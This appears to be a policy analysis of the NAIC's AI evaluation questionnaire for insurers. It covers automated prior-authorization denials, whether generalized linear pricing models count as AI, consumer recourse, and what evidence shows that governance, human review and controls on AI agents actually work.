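Not all the advocates reject the project. Eric Ellsworth, an independent advocate who works on health insurance, praised the Working Group's focus on governance in a letter the NAIC published alongside ACLI's. But he wanted regulators to check whether an automated process as a whole harms people, not only whether each AI tool does.

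The harshest criticism concerned the Model Bulletin, on which much of the Supplement rests. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Birny Birnbaum, executive director of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, who called the bulletin "devoid of any actual guidance." He complained that it tells insurers to obey the law without telling them how. He had pressed for rules on proxy discrimination, the use of a neutral factor, such as credit history, that stands in for a protected one, such as race. The NAIC's 2020 principles called on insurers to avoid this, but the bulletin does not address it. Kathleen Birrane, the bulletin's main author, told Hilton that regulators fundamentally disagree about the concept and would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it.

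Some critics blame regulators' ties to the industry. Birrane left the law firm DLA Piper, spent four years as Maryland's commissioner, and then returned to the firm, where she leads its US insurance regulatory practice. Members of the advocacy group Public Citizen picketed the NAIC's summer 2025 meeting and asked regulators to sign an anti-corruption pledge, but none did. Birrane answered that she "already had a great practice" and had stayed in office two years longer than planned. The NAIC replied that state ethics laws apply to every regulator and that it has its own conflict-of-interest policy, though Hilton found that the policy doesn't cover regulators who leave to lobby former colleagues. Birrane's return to the firm doesn't show that she weakened the bulletin, and disagreement among regulators could plausibly explain what it omits.

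### How an automated denial can happen

The advocates' concerns are clearest in prior authorization. Health insurers have traditionally had qualified staff compare a patient's records with written coverage policies. To automate this work, someone has to turn policies written for doctors into code. Ellsworth's letter warns that an insurer can end up with three versions of the same rules in a vendor's prior authorization platform, its own claims system, and the written policy it publishes to doctors.

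Suppose the written policy covers a back scan after six weeks of physical therapy, or sooner if therapy would be unsafe. The vendor codes the six weeks but leaves out the exception, so the platform refuses a scan for a patient whose bone disease rules out therapy. Her doctor calls and points to the published policy. The employee who takes the call finds the exception in the claims system and can't explain the refusal. If such patients account for 1% of requests, the platform could wrongly refuse all of them and still decide 99% of requests correctly. Ellsworth thinks such errors are likely because companies test mainly on common cases.

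A human reviewer may not help someone whose request was refused. According to Ellsworth, most insurers judge reviewers by how many cases they handle in a given time. Confirming a refusal is quicker than overriding it if the reviewer can confirm with a click but must request records by hand to override.

The Supplement could miss much of this. A platform that only applies human-written rules might count as an AI system, but it would contain no AI model because it learns nothing from data. The insurer could then leave the consumer-impact columns of Exhibit A empty, and Exhibit C would not apply.

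Federal investigators have established that insurers wrongly deny care, but not that AI is the cause. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on a sample of denials from June 2019 by large Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that cover many older Americans in place of traditional Medicare. Of the denied prior authorization requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Of the denied payment requests, 18% met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurers' own billing rules. The inspector general traced most of these payment denials to mistakes by human reviewers and to processing system errors, such as incorrect programming or updates. These system errors are close to the cause Ellsworth fears, but they can occur without AI.

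According to a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee, UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. These figures don't show how many denials were wrong or whether automation caused the increase.

The best-known claims about AI itself are still allegations. In 2023 the estates of two policyholders sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it overrode doctors' judgment using a model called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care. The company denies that the model makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. A court assumes at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not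 decide whether the model had wrongly denied anyone care.

State examiners could do little about these cases even with a better questionnaire. Federal law governs most of what Medicare Advantage plans do and leaves states to regulate mainly licensing and solvency. The Supplement would be more useful for the health insurance that individuals and smaller employers buy, where states have more authority over how companies decide claims.

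### Procedures and results

An insurer can accurately describe its prior authorization controls without revealing how many patients it wrongly refused. In an early draft of Exhibit A, regulators planned to collect one rough measure of results, the number of consumer complaints resulting from AI systems in each business area over the past year.

Consumer representatives and AHIP had both commented on that column before regulators removed it, according to the NAIC's reply of November 2025. Amanda Theisen of Iowa said regulators still considered the information important and might look for another way to gather it. The removal was defensible, because patients rarely know whether software contributed to a denial and so can't complain about its role. The number of denials each automated process produced and the share the insurer reversed on appeal would be more useful, but Version 5.0 includes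 neither.

Regulators also cut a question about how a company verifies that a "human in the loop" is "consistently and meaningfully contributing to the decision." Diana Sherman of Pennsylvania said regulators had moved away from several checklist questions because such information should generally come from requests about higher-risk models. But Exhibit C, which covers those models, has no equivalent question. The narrative form of Exhibit B covers whether a human is in the loop but not whether that person ever changes a result.

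Ellsworth proposed asking insurers for evidence that would be harder to supply with a policy document. Insurers would run "standard patients" through prior authorization, ordinary claims processing and human review, and compare the answers. In the back scan example, the platform would refuse the scan for the patient with bone disease while the other two would approve it, which would expose the missing exception. Insurers would also test the handoffs between software and staff, and show that a policy change reaches every system that uses the policy.

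The regulators reply that existing law already covers results. This answers any suggestion that the Supplement excuses insurers from responsibility for them, but it is a less persuasive reason to leave results out of the form, because knowing the results would help examiners decide which claim files to pull. Whether regulators should require statistical tests of fairness is a separate question.

### Letting insurers decide what is high-risk

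Consumer representatives, annuity insurers, and the regulators of Pennsylvania and Connecticut were among those who raised questions about risk assessment and asked for guidance or a definition of "high-risk," according to the NAIC's reply. Regulators left the decision to each company "at this stage."

Since then, the definitions have come to focus less on consumers, whom the advocates represent. Inherent risk is now limited to economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting, a limit that earlier drafts did not include. Those drafts also defined the "degree of potential harm to consumers" as how severely a bad outcome might hurt someone economically. The NAIC's list of changes includes the removal of that definition but gives no reason for it.

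Even an insurers' group, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, questioned another definition. It doubted that regulators wanted to limit an "adverse consumer outcome" to a violation, as the Model Bulletin does, and suggested that they meant to include events such as a nonrenewal that hurts a customer without breaking any rule. Version 5.0 keeps the limit. An insurer that believed its model complied with the law could therefore conclude that the model posed little risk of an adverse outcome, although the examiner is there to check whether it complies.

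### What the public can learn

Insurers' answers are confidential, so someone choosing between two health plans can't use them to find out which one lets software recommend denials, and a journalist can't check whether an insurance department followed up on a troubling answer. The NAIC lists consumer representatives among those who commented on confidentiality, but its summary does not separate their arguments from the insurers'.

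The usual defense of confidentiality is that insurers are more candid when competitors and opposing lawyers can't read their answers. This is persuasive for some questions, such as those about a model's limitations, which a company would answer as vaguely as it could if it expected to see its answer in a lawsuit. The defense is weaker for simple facts, such as how many models a company uses in claims, because regulators can compel insurers to disclose them and can check the answers.

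Even if an insurer's answers to the Supplement are confidential, a violation they help an examiner find might become public, because many states publish the final reports of their market conduct examinations. A state that sent the questions as a separate inquiry might never produce such a report.

Regulators could publish totals without exposing any company's trade secrets, as the NAIC did with its surveys. A count of health insurers that let software recommend denials would not help anyone choose a plan, but it would let the public see whether the practice was spreading. The count would have to be national or regional, because in a state with only three health insurers, readers could guess which ones it described.

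### Notice, correction and appeal

At the November 2025 meeting, Peter Kochenburger, a law professor and NAIC consumer representative, noted that a model law on AI seemed to be missing from the agenda for the next session. According to the NAIC's minutes, he believed this would delay specific rights for consumers, particularly a right to review and correct the information an insurer uses about them. For example, if a model raised a home insurance premium because an old aerial photograph showed a damaged roof, the owner could send proof of a new one, provided she knew that the photograph had affected her premium.

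Federal law provides some of these protections. An insurer that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell that person, who can dispute errors in the report. Most health plans must offer an internal appeal and then an independent outside review. But these laws generally do not require the insurer to disclose that AI contributed to the decision, and a patient who doesn't know how the insurer decided may struggle to say what went wrong.

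People also rarely appeal. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials are reversed. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all denials, but it would still be a good reason for an examiner to look at denials that nobody appealed.

Ellsworth proposed that patients and doctors be able to look up a plan's complete rules in readable form, and that the insurer state which version is legally binding. He also wanted the insurer to track every challenge to an automated decision and make sure that its phone staff can access the vendor's system. When Ellsworth raised recourse in November, Commissioner Humphreys suggested returning to it later, since line-by-line comments on the draft would be most helpful.

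Florida's regulators, who were about to join the pilot, had a similar concern. Nicole Crockett suggested adding a question about how insurers inform consumers when they use AI in claims or underwriting. The checklist in version 5.0 covers how a company promotes awareness through disclosures and notices, "as appropriate." An examiner could learn from the answer that a company tells its customers nothing, but the Supplement would not require the company to inform them.

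Regulators can fairly reply that a questionnaire cannot create rights, and that it is a first step toward deciding on tougher rules, as Commissioner Ommen argued in September 2025. NAIC minutes (2025) show that the Working Group was considering whether a model law might require disclosures about AI systems and data, or cover health insurance alone. Humphreys also wanted to poll NAIC members on disclosure and transparency. But he said in November that they had made no decision on a model law, and the information regulators are gathering gives no new protection to a patient who is refused a scan in the meantime.

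### The edits regulators accepted

The advocates won some changes to the text. In the draft from early 2026, NAIC staff credit Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program with one edit to the background section and one to the instructions. The edit to the instructions probably added "certification" to the kinds of review the document can support, because ACLI had proposed most of the other additions to that passage. In health insurance, certification usually means the approval a plan needs before it can be sold in an Affordable Care Act marketplace. If regulators meant this, a state could use the questions before a plan reaches customers.

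Staff credit another advocate, Lauren Finke, with adding what appears to be the phrase "level of care determination" to Exhibit A's row on prior authorization. Such a decision might determine whether someone with an addiction gets residential treatment or weekly appointments. An insurer could approve treatment and still use a model to choose the cheaper kind, which the row would miss without the added words. Version 5.0 keeps both phrases.

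Ellsworth had less success. The NAIC's summary of comments on the second draft lists end-to-end testing of automated processes and accessible redress, but version 5.0 has no specific question about either. The closest additions cover how a company finds and resolves errors, oversees vendors' systems and makes its models explainable. An insurer could answer the question on explainability by describing what its data scientists can see, without giving patients any explanation.

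Other edits went against the advocates. An earlier checklist covered how the company "ensures" that it identifies, tracks and addresses complaints about AI, and that consumers are aware of its use. A member company of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that "ensure" implied a legal requirement. The drafters changed the verb to "considers" for complaints and "promotes" for consumer awareness, to avoid that impression, according to a margin note. They also dropped an item on how the company ensures that it uses AI ethically, but kept "ensures" for compliance with state and federal law.

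## Whether ordinary statistical pricing models should count as AI

In a letter dated July 21, 2026, which the NAIC included in its August materials, the life insurers' trade group, ACLI, asked regulators to exclude predictive models with transparent structures, and "at minimum" generalized linear models (GLMs). Insurers have priced policies with GLMs for decades. A company with hundreds of them could report hundreds of AI models or only a handful, depending on whether GLMs count as AI. The exclusion could change what companies report more than any new definition of materiality.

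### How a GLM sets a price

A GLM estimates an average outcome, such as how many claims a driver will make in a year, from facts the insurer knows about the driver. Its general form is:

g(E[Y]) = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn

Y is the outcome, and E[Y] is its expected value, the average over many similar drivers. Each x is a characteristic written as a number, such as 1 for a young driver and 0 for anyone else. Each b is a coefficient, or weight, and b0 is the value of the sum on the right for a driver whose x values are all zero. The function g, called the link, relates the expected outcome to that sum.

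For claim frequency, car insurers usually use the natural logarithm as the link. The sum then gives the logarithm of expected claims, so the insurer reverses the logarithm by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the sum. Raising e to a sum gives the same result as raising it to each term and multiplying, so the added terms become multiplied factors:

E[Y] = e^b0 × e^(b1x1) × ... × e^(bnxn)

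Suppose b0 is −2.996, the coefficient for young drivers is 0.405 and the coefficient for urban drivers is 0.182. Reversing the logarithm gives a base frequency of 0.05 claims a year, a young-driver factor of 1.5 and an urban factor of 1.2.

| Driver | Sum of terms | Expected claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Older, rural | −2.996 | 0.05 |
| Young, rural | −2.591 | 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 |
| Older, urban | −2.814 | 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 |
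| Young, urban | −2.409 | 0.05 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.09 |

The insurer would therefore expect nine claims a year from every hundred young urban drivers. It would multiply that frequency by the average cost of a claim, which is often estimated with a second GLM, and add its expenses and profit to get the premium.

The coefficients come from past claims. If age were the only characteristic, an actuary could work out the factor by hand. Suppose 10,000 older drivers made 500 claims in a year, or 0.05 each, and 2,000 young drivers made 150, or 0.075 each. The factor for young drivers is 0.075 divided by 0.05, or 1.5. With more characteristics, the effects can overlap. Young drivers may be more likely to live in cities, for example, so a computer has to separate the effect of age from the effect of location. An actuary chooses the characteristics, the link and a probability distribution for the claims,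 and the computer finds the coefficients that make the observed claims most likely.

A computer learns the factors from data, but the finished model is a fixed formula that only multiplies them until someone fits it again. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two stages matters.

### The case for leaving GLMs out

Anyone who can read a table of rating factors can trace how a GLM sets a price. An examiner who sees an urban factor of 1.2 can ask for the claims behind it and recalculate a customer's premium with a calculator. A neural network may have millions of weights, and none has a comparable meaning on its own.

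The Actuarial Association of Europe makes this argument more fully in *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026). It describes GLMs as models that people can readily understand, validate and challenge, and that need human intervention for any material change. It also warns that a broad classification would take supervisors' time away from newer AI that they understand less well. American insurance departments have the same problem, because staff reading about a company's GLMs would have less time for its AI agents.

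ACLI adds in its letter that fixed formulas may already come under regulators' review of rates. This is often true for car and home insurance. According to the NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, states can refer an insurer's rating model to a team at the NAIC for a free technical review. The team requires comprehensive documentation and has a checklist specifically for GLMs. It advises the state, which makes the final decision, and shares its reports with other states that have signed the same confidentiality agreement. An insurer whose model has been through this review could fairly ask why an examiner needs a separate AI questionnaire to find it.

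But the argument from rate review is weaker for life insurers, whom ACLI represents. The NAIC's team reviews property and casualty models, and states generally do not review life insurance premiums in the same way. Rate review also doesn't cover every GLM. An insurer might use one to predict which claims will end in a lawsuit or which customers will leave, and would have no reason to include either model in a rate filing.

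The argument that GLMs should be excluded because they stay fixed once fitted is even weaker, since the same is true of many complex models that ACLI accepts as AI. An insurer can, for example, train a neural network, freeze its weights and use it unchanged for a year. Transparency is therefore the best reason to treat GLMs differently.

### What Europe's insurance authority asked for

To support its request, ACLI cited the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU body whose board includes national insurance supervisors. EIOPA's view carries weight because supervisors would have to oversee insurers under the exclusion and don't earn premiums themselves.

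EIOPA addressed a narrower problem than ACLI did. The high-risk class in the EU's AI Act includes systems for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, according to EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). Car and home insurance pricing is not in that class. Companies that develop or use high-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements.

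In April 2026 EIOPA published its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation proposal* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe says the letter proposed explicitly excluding GLMs and generalized additive models (GAMs) "under human supervision" from the high-risk class when insurers use them for life and health pricing or risk assessment. A GAM is similar to a GLM but can fit a smooth curve for each characteristic, so the effect of age could fall steeply after 18, level off and rise again after 70. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026), EIOPA's main reason is that GLMs have been in use since the 1980s and are not autonomous.

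ACLI cited a later document, EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), which EIOPA sent to the European Commission on July 10. According to ACLI's summary, EIOPA concluded that the risks of these models arise primarily from governance and business practices, not from their architecture. ACLI has an interest in the outcome, but its summary is consistent with the exclusion that EIOPA had been seeking since April.

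Even if ACLI's summary is accurate, the conclusion does not clearly support leaving GLMs out of the Supplement. If the danger in a GLM comes from how a company governs and uses it, an examiner has good reason to ask about its governance and use. Most of Exhibit B is about governance, and several questions in Exhibit C are about how a company tests and monitors a model. The same finding could justify exempting GLMs from rules written for opaque models while still including them in a questionnaire about oversight.

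The consequences are also much smaller in the United States. In Europe, the high-risk label will bring duties on conformity assessment and human oversight from December 2027, according to a July summary by the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026). A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the law's requirements. In the Supplement, the machine learning label leads only to a number in a column and perhaps an entry in an inventory.

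In a consultation response listed in their April press release, the European actuaries argued that GLMs should not be classed as high-risk unless they produce direct, significant effects on people's rights without human review. When a customer asks for a car insurance quote online, software usually applies the model's factors and returns a price in seconds. People oversaw the model's development, but nobody reviewed that customer's price. A regulator could read the exception as covering such a quote, at least if the price were high enough to keep someone from getting insurance.

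#### Two definitions of AI

European and American regulators also use different definitions. The German Association of Actuaries (2026) treats autonomy, adaptiveness and the ability to infer as the decisive tests for separating AI from classical statistics under the AI Act. An adaptive system can keep learning after the company puts it into use, which a GLM cannot do, but the Act does not require an AI system to be adaptive.

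The European Commission's guidelines also help insurers. A footnote in EIOPA's 2025 Opinion, quoted by the pricing blog Burning Cost (2026), cites them and puts systems that speed up or approximate "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition. Both methods are GLMs with particular link functions, so it would be odd to exclude them and include other GLMs. But the footnote does not name GLMs as a class, and in November 2025 the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) was still asking EIOPA to confirm that they were excluded. By July 2026 the association was warning that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems could capture standard actuarial techniques.

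In version 5.0, the NAIC defines an AI model as the part of an AI system that "learns from data" through computational, statistical or machine learning techniques. Estimating a young-driver factor from 650 claims fits that definition, but a rule that an underwriter wrote by hand, such as refusing drivers with four accidents, does not. ACLI had asked regulators to exclude rule-based models and fixed formulas from the definition of an AI system. Regulators did not do so, but the new definition of an AI model should at least keep handwritten rules out of the model counts.

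### How a transparent model can treat groups differently

The main argument for counting generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI concerns their inputs. Even when the weight a model gives to location is fully visible, the model can affect two groups of people differently on average, with no data on who belongs to which group.

Suppose 60% of the drivers in one group live in the urban zone, compared with 20% in another. The urban factor is 1.2 and everyone else's location factor is 1. The averages are:

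First group: (0.6 × 1.2) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.12

Second group: (0.2 × 1.2) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.04

If the groups are otherwise alike, the model predicts claims about 7.7% higher for the first group. With a base frequency of 0.05 and an average claim of $5,000, that is $280 a year per driver, compared with $260 for the second group. The model does not use group membership as an input, and two drivers in the same zone with the same characteristics pay the same price.

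This gap does not prove unfair discrimination. If urban drivers do make 20% more claims, the factor reflects a difference in risk, and insurers are normally allowed to charge for that. But if the factor is too high, it overcharges the first group more on average. Suppose the correct urban factor is 1.1, and the insurer's figure is higher because it relied on claims from before a dangerous junction was rebuilt. The correct averages would then be 1.06 and 1.02, so the error adds 0.06 to the first group's average factor, three times the 0.02 it adds to the second's.

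A GLM's transparency helps an examiner find the source of such a gap, but not detect it. The table of factors would show the 1.2 but not where members of each group live, and many insurers do not collect data on characteristics such as race. The examiner would need another data source, or a statistical estimate, to discover that the factor affects the groups differently.

GLMs can also have opaque inputs. A home insurer might buy a roof-condition score that a vendor's neural network produces from aerial photographs, then use the score in a GLM. An examiner could see that a poor score raises the premium by 15%, but not why a particular roof received one. Responding to EIOPA, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) asked it to clarify what it expects when insurers embed GLMs in more complex or partly automated systems. The association also named automated claims handling and property and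 casualty pricing as areas where AI could pose significant risks and affect fairness, although pricing in those lines is outside Europe's high-risk class.

If regulators exempted GLMs by name, a company could put most of a model's complexity into a purchased score and report only that it priced with an exempt model. The score might still count as AI, but an examiner would have to know it existed and trace it into a model missing from the inventory.

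### From exclusion to separate columns

The regulators changed their position on GLMs. At the December 2025 session in Florida, Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies raised the inclusion of GLMs, which the questionnaire had previously excluded, and suggested that the Working Group settle the scope and definitions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). Her remark about GLMs implies that version 2.0, then under discussion, had dropped the exclusion.

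It had not done so when the pilot began in March. Version 4.0 did not define a GLM, and companies had to report a single count of models in each category of impact. A company that considered its pricing models ordinary statistics could have left them out in good faith, while a more cautious competitor could have counted them all.

On July 22, the day after ACLI wrote its letter, the Working Group heard a panel on GLMs and AI governance. The agenda (NAIC, 2026) lists the speakers as Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries, Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society and Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries. The two societies educate and qualify actuaries, with the Casualty Actuarial Society specializing in property and casualty insurance, and the Academy represents the US profession on public policy. Their members build many of these models, so they know how the models fail but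 may also prefer lighter oversight of their own work. The NAIC's official summary of its August meeting records only the panel's subject, not whether the actuaries wanted GLMs counted as AI.

Version 5.0 appeared less than six weeks later and rejected ACLI's exclusion. Its new guidance calls GLMs a machine learning technique, and its definitions place machine learning within AI. The guidance warns that GLMs, like other such techniques, can cause unfair discrimination and need effective governance, from data quality to monitoring after launch. Exhibit A has separate columns for GLMs, which the NAIC's text says are meant to give regulators "flexibility in determining their scope of interest."

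This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the decision to each examiner. If Iowa sets the GLM column aside and Virginia follows up on every model in it, an insurer operating in both states faces different inquiries based on the same form.

Version 5.0 also does not specify whether a regularized GLM belongs in the column for GLMs or the one for "Other AI/ML Models." Many car and home insurers use regularized GLMs, which include a penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero to limit the effect of chance patterns in small amounts of data. A penalty might reduce the young-driver coefficient from 0.405 to 0.262, for example, which would lower the factor from 1.5 to 1.3. According to an NAIC appendix on reviewing these models, the results are generally identical to those of a standard GLM when the penalty is zero.

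GAMs have a similar problem. ACLI and EIOPA group them with GLMs because people can inspect both, but version 5.0 does not mention GAMs. An insurer reading the headings literally would count its GAMs in the same column as its neural networks. Mixing models an actuary can plot with models nobody can fully explain would make the column less useful for deciding what to examine next. Regulators could fix this by adding a sentence to the instructions.

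Insurers and actuaries could have raised these points in the comment period planned for September, but a search up to December 5, 2026 found no published comments on the GLM guidance.

### What depends on the answer

Whether generalized linear models (GLMs) count as AI has a large effect on how many models a company reports. Suppose a car insurer sells five kinds of coverage and prices each with two GLMs, one for the frequency of claims and one for their cost. If it fits these ten models separately in each of thirty states, it has 300. If it also has three other models, such as one that estimates repair costs from photographs, it would report three models without GLMs and 303 with them. Version 5.0 has no rule on whether thirty state versions of one model count once or thirty times, so another insurer with the same practices might report 13.

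Once the company has counted its models, entering 300 instead of 10 takes no more effort, but the inventory would take more work. Under Version 5.0, the company would give seven pieces of information on each model in the areas the regulator selects, so 300 GLMs would need 2,100 entries, although many would be copies. ACLI's warning that including such models "would substantially expand reporting obligations" is plausible for a company like this one.

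This argument is less persuasive in states that have issued the Model Bulletin. The bulletin expects insurers to keep an inventory of their predictive models, and its definition of such models covers the use of algorithms on historical data to predict outcomes. A pricing GLM fits that definition whether or not anyone calls it AI. An insurer that has followed the bulletin should therefore already have most of the list, though it may need to add risk ratings.

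The machine learning label could also affect how regulators read the bulletin. The Supplement cannot amend the bulletin, but the two documents share many definitions. An examiner who has just read that GLMs are machine learning may expect to find them in the company's AIS Program. An insurer that wrote its program only for newer technology would then have to explain why it left GLMs out.

Whether a model is called AI is a poor guide to its risk, however. Suppose an insurer uses a GLM to price 500,000 car policies with an average annual premium of $1,000, and a generative model to draft advertising headlines. If the GLM's prices are 2% too high, customers overpay by $10 million a year. The generative model is far more complicated and harder to explain, but a person reads each headline before publication and can reject it.

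Imsirovic of AM Best warned regulators in August against judging AI's risk by its label. According to the NAIC's minutes, he also thought that poor surrounding processes could make a sound predictive model riskier than more sophisticated AI that a company had integrated and controlled well. A good example would be a GLM that nobody has refitted for six years, at a company where nobody remembers why the model produces higher prices in certain ZIP codes.

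Regulators were therefore right to keep GLMs in the questionnaire, since a blanket exclusion would hide some of the models with the largest effects on consumers. But ACLI is right that an examiner will often learn little from a second description of a model that the department has already reviewed. The Supplement's rule on earlier submissions may offer a way to avoid this repetition, because the earlier information need not have been submitted in response to the Supplement. If the examiner agreed, a car insurer could list its pricing GLMs by name, point to the rate filing for each one, and give full details only for the models that regulators have not yet seen.

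## Whether descriptions of controls show that consumers are treated fairly

Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries told the Working Group in July 2026 that the consumer a model affects doesn't care whether regulators call it AI, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). The consumer cares about the result, and a company's description of its controls may show little about that.

Suppose two life insurers buy the same underwriting model and give a regulator identical, truthful answers about it. Each has a written AIS Program, monitors the model every month, and has an underwriter review every rejection the model recommends. At the first company, monitoring shows that the model has begun recommending rejection for many more applicants with well-controlled diabetes, so the company stops using the model for those applicants until it finds the cause. At the second, monitoring shows the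 same change and nobody acts. The regulator can't tell from the answers that only the first company protected its applicants.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best made the same point to the Working Group on August 13. According to the NAIC's minutes, he said that two companies can have the same policy but "very different governance in practice." Regulators can tell such companies apart by asking for proof that the controls work or by measuring what happens to customers.

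### Asking for evidence instead of policies

As a rating agency, AM Best is interested in governance largely because of what a failure might cost the insurer. Imsirovic offered his ideas for discussion, and they do not change AM Best's rating criteria. In slides that the NAIC published, he distinguishes "documentary" governance, where a company answers questions with policies, from "operational" governance, where it answers with evidence.

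The amount of evidence he would expect depends on the five factors he would use to judge a system's risk. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Factor | What to find out | A system that needs stronger controls |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | How directly the output affects a consumer or the company's finances | One that recommends rejecting disability claims |
| Autonomy | Whether the system assists, informs or acts | One that pays claims without approval |
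| Explainability | Whether the company can reconstruct why it got a particular result | One that gives a score without reasons |
| Speed of change | How quickly drift or a vendor's update can alter results | One that its vendor updates every month |
| Dependence on a third party | How far the insurer can audit, test and override the system | One whose contract forbids independent tests |

These factors are a good guide to where an examiner should look, but none of them measures fairness. An insurer could build a simple pricing model itself, understand every part of it, change it once a year, and still overcharge some customers. However, Imsirovic included testing for bias and proxy discrimination among the basic controls for predictive models.

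For those models, he would look for monitoring that led the company to act, such as by adjusting a threshold, limiting the model's use or adding human review. He considered a dashboard weak evidence if the company never changed anything because of it. He would also want the company to decide in advance which changes to a model or its data require a new review. Otherwise, people who want to keep using a model can decide afterward that a change was too small to matter.

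For generative AI, useful evidence includes what the company did when its vendor updated the underlying model. A good record might show that the insurer reran 500 old claim files through the new version, found that 12 summaries now left out an injury, and delayed the update until the vendor fixed the problem. A policy requiring "appropriate testing of vendor changes" would not show whether the insurer did any testing or what it found. R. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries told the July meeting that companies should also show that a generative system's output is consistent across repeated runs. An insurer could check this by having the system summarize the same file twenty times and comparing the results.

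Jason Lapham, a Colorado regulator, suggested another kind of record at that meeting. He said it is important to know when an insurer has decided not to use a model, or not to use it for a certain purpose, and why. A record of such a decision is good evidence because it shows that the company's review can lead it to reject or limit a model. If a company has approved all forty models it reviewed, it may choose its models well, or its review may be a formality.

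Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked in August how regulators should distinguish between levels of governance. Imsirovic answered that he would look for a pattern rather than a single document. That is sensible, since almost any company could find one case in which its controls worked.

#### How much of this evidence exists

Commissioner Ommen asked whether insurers had begun to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic said that he had learned about most of them in conversation and had not seen much documentation. His remark is only weak evidence that the records are missing, because AM Best doesn't formally collect them and a company may have records that it doesn't show a rating agency. Examiners can find out more easily because they can require companies to produce the records.

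Imsirovic thought insurers struggled most with adapting their operations to AI. Typically, a trial goes well and the tool spreads through the company before people have changed their work to suit it. For example, an AIS Program might accurately describe how five adjusters use a claims tool under close supervision, but be badly out of date once two hundred are using it.

A regulator may also need to look at several companies together. Imsirovic warned that if many insurers rely on one vendor, a single weakness can affect all of them, but each company sees only its own dependence. A consumer wrongly rejected by one insurer can usually apply to another, but that won't help if the other insurer uses the same faulty model. Companies name the vendor in Exhibit C, so a department could find these overlaps by comparing their answers.

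### Whether human review changes anything

When Imsirovic asks about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Scott Kosnoff of Faegre Drinker told Law Week Colorado that this helps only if that person is "the right human," someone who is attentive, trained and aware of the system's limitations. He warned that people tend to become complacent and cut corners.

Imsirovic's slides include the question of whether the review is substantive given the volume of work and the time available. An examiner can get a rough answer by dividing a reviewer's working time by the number of files. A reviewer who handles 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm a date of birth but not to read a medical history.

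Imsirovic would also ask for an example in which a reviewer challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. The share of results that reviewers change would be more informative than one example, but it can be hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers at one insurer reverse 80 of every 1,000 rejections that a model recommends, while those at another reverse 2. A company that sells AI for claims letters suggested in Coverager that if a review always ends in approval, it may be only a formality. But the second insurer's reviewers would also make few changes if its model was nearly always right.

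An examiner could tell these explanations apart by having an experienced underwriter decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's recommendations. If that underwriter would have accepted 70 of the 1,000 applicants, the reviewers who reversed only 2 rejections were probably missing mistakes. But some disagreement is normal, and Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society pointed out in July that different examiners may reach different outcomes on an identical claim. It would therefore help to have two underwriters decide the sample separately and see how often they disagree.

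Even careful review can miss unfair treatment of a group, because a reviewer sees one application at a time and each decision may look reasonable by itself. Finding a pattern across thousands of applicants requires comparing the results.

### The extra evidence needed for AI agents

AI agents need further controls because they can affect a customer before anyone reviews their actions. Imsirovic cited a UK AI Security Institute and Bank of England study of more than 177,000 tools that developers built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover agents in general. Most of the insurers' agents he sees are still pilots, so regulators have some time to decide what evidence to require.

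He would want to know whether the company has tested the agent's permissions and logs its actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. He would also look for a kill switch, a way to return the process to a safe state, and a person with authority to override the agent. The approval an agent needs should depend on the action, since looking up a policy is much less serious than changing coverage or sending a payment.

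An example shows why an insurer needs several of these controls. Suppose an AI agent closes a claim when a customer has not answered a request for documents within 30 days. After a software update, the agent no longer recognizes replies sent by e-mail and wrongly closes 150 claims a day. The company notices after eight days and 1,200 wrongly closed claims. The kill switch stops the agent from closing more, but doesn't help the 1,200 customers already affected. To help them, the company needs a log of which claims the agent closed and why, and a tested way to reopen them. Even then, it can't fully undo the harm to a customer who has already borrowed money to repair a car.

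An agent may also carry information from one task to another. Imsirovic said this raises questions about what the agent keeps, how long it keeps it, and whether the insurer can correct or delete it when a policyholder asks. If an agent has stored a mistaken suspicion of fraud, it may still use that suspicion in later tasks even after the insurer corrects the claim file.

Version 5.0 has one question directly about these risks, in the narrative form of Exhibit B, where the insurer explains how it assesses the "autonomy, reversibility, and reporting impact risk" of its AI systems. A company could answer that it rates each system from one to five on each risk, without disclosing whether it has ever tried to stop or reverse an agent's work. The draft's more general questions about testing might elicit some of this information, but it has no specific question about permissions, action logs or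 kill switches. An examiner who finds an agent in the model inventory should ask for the date and result of the last shutdown test.

### Comparing what happens to different groups

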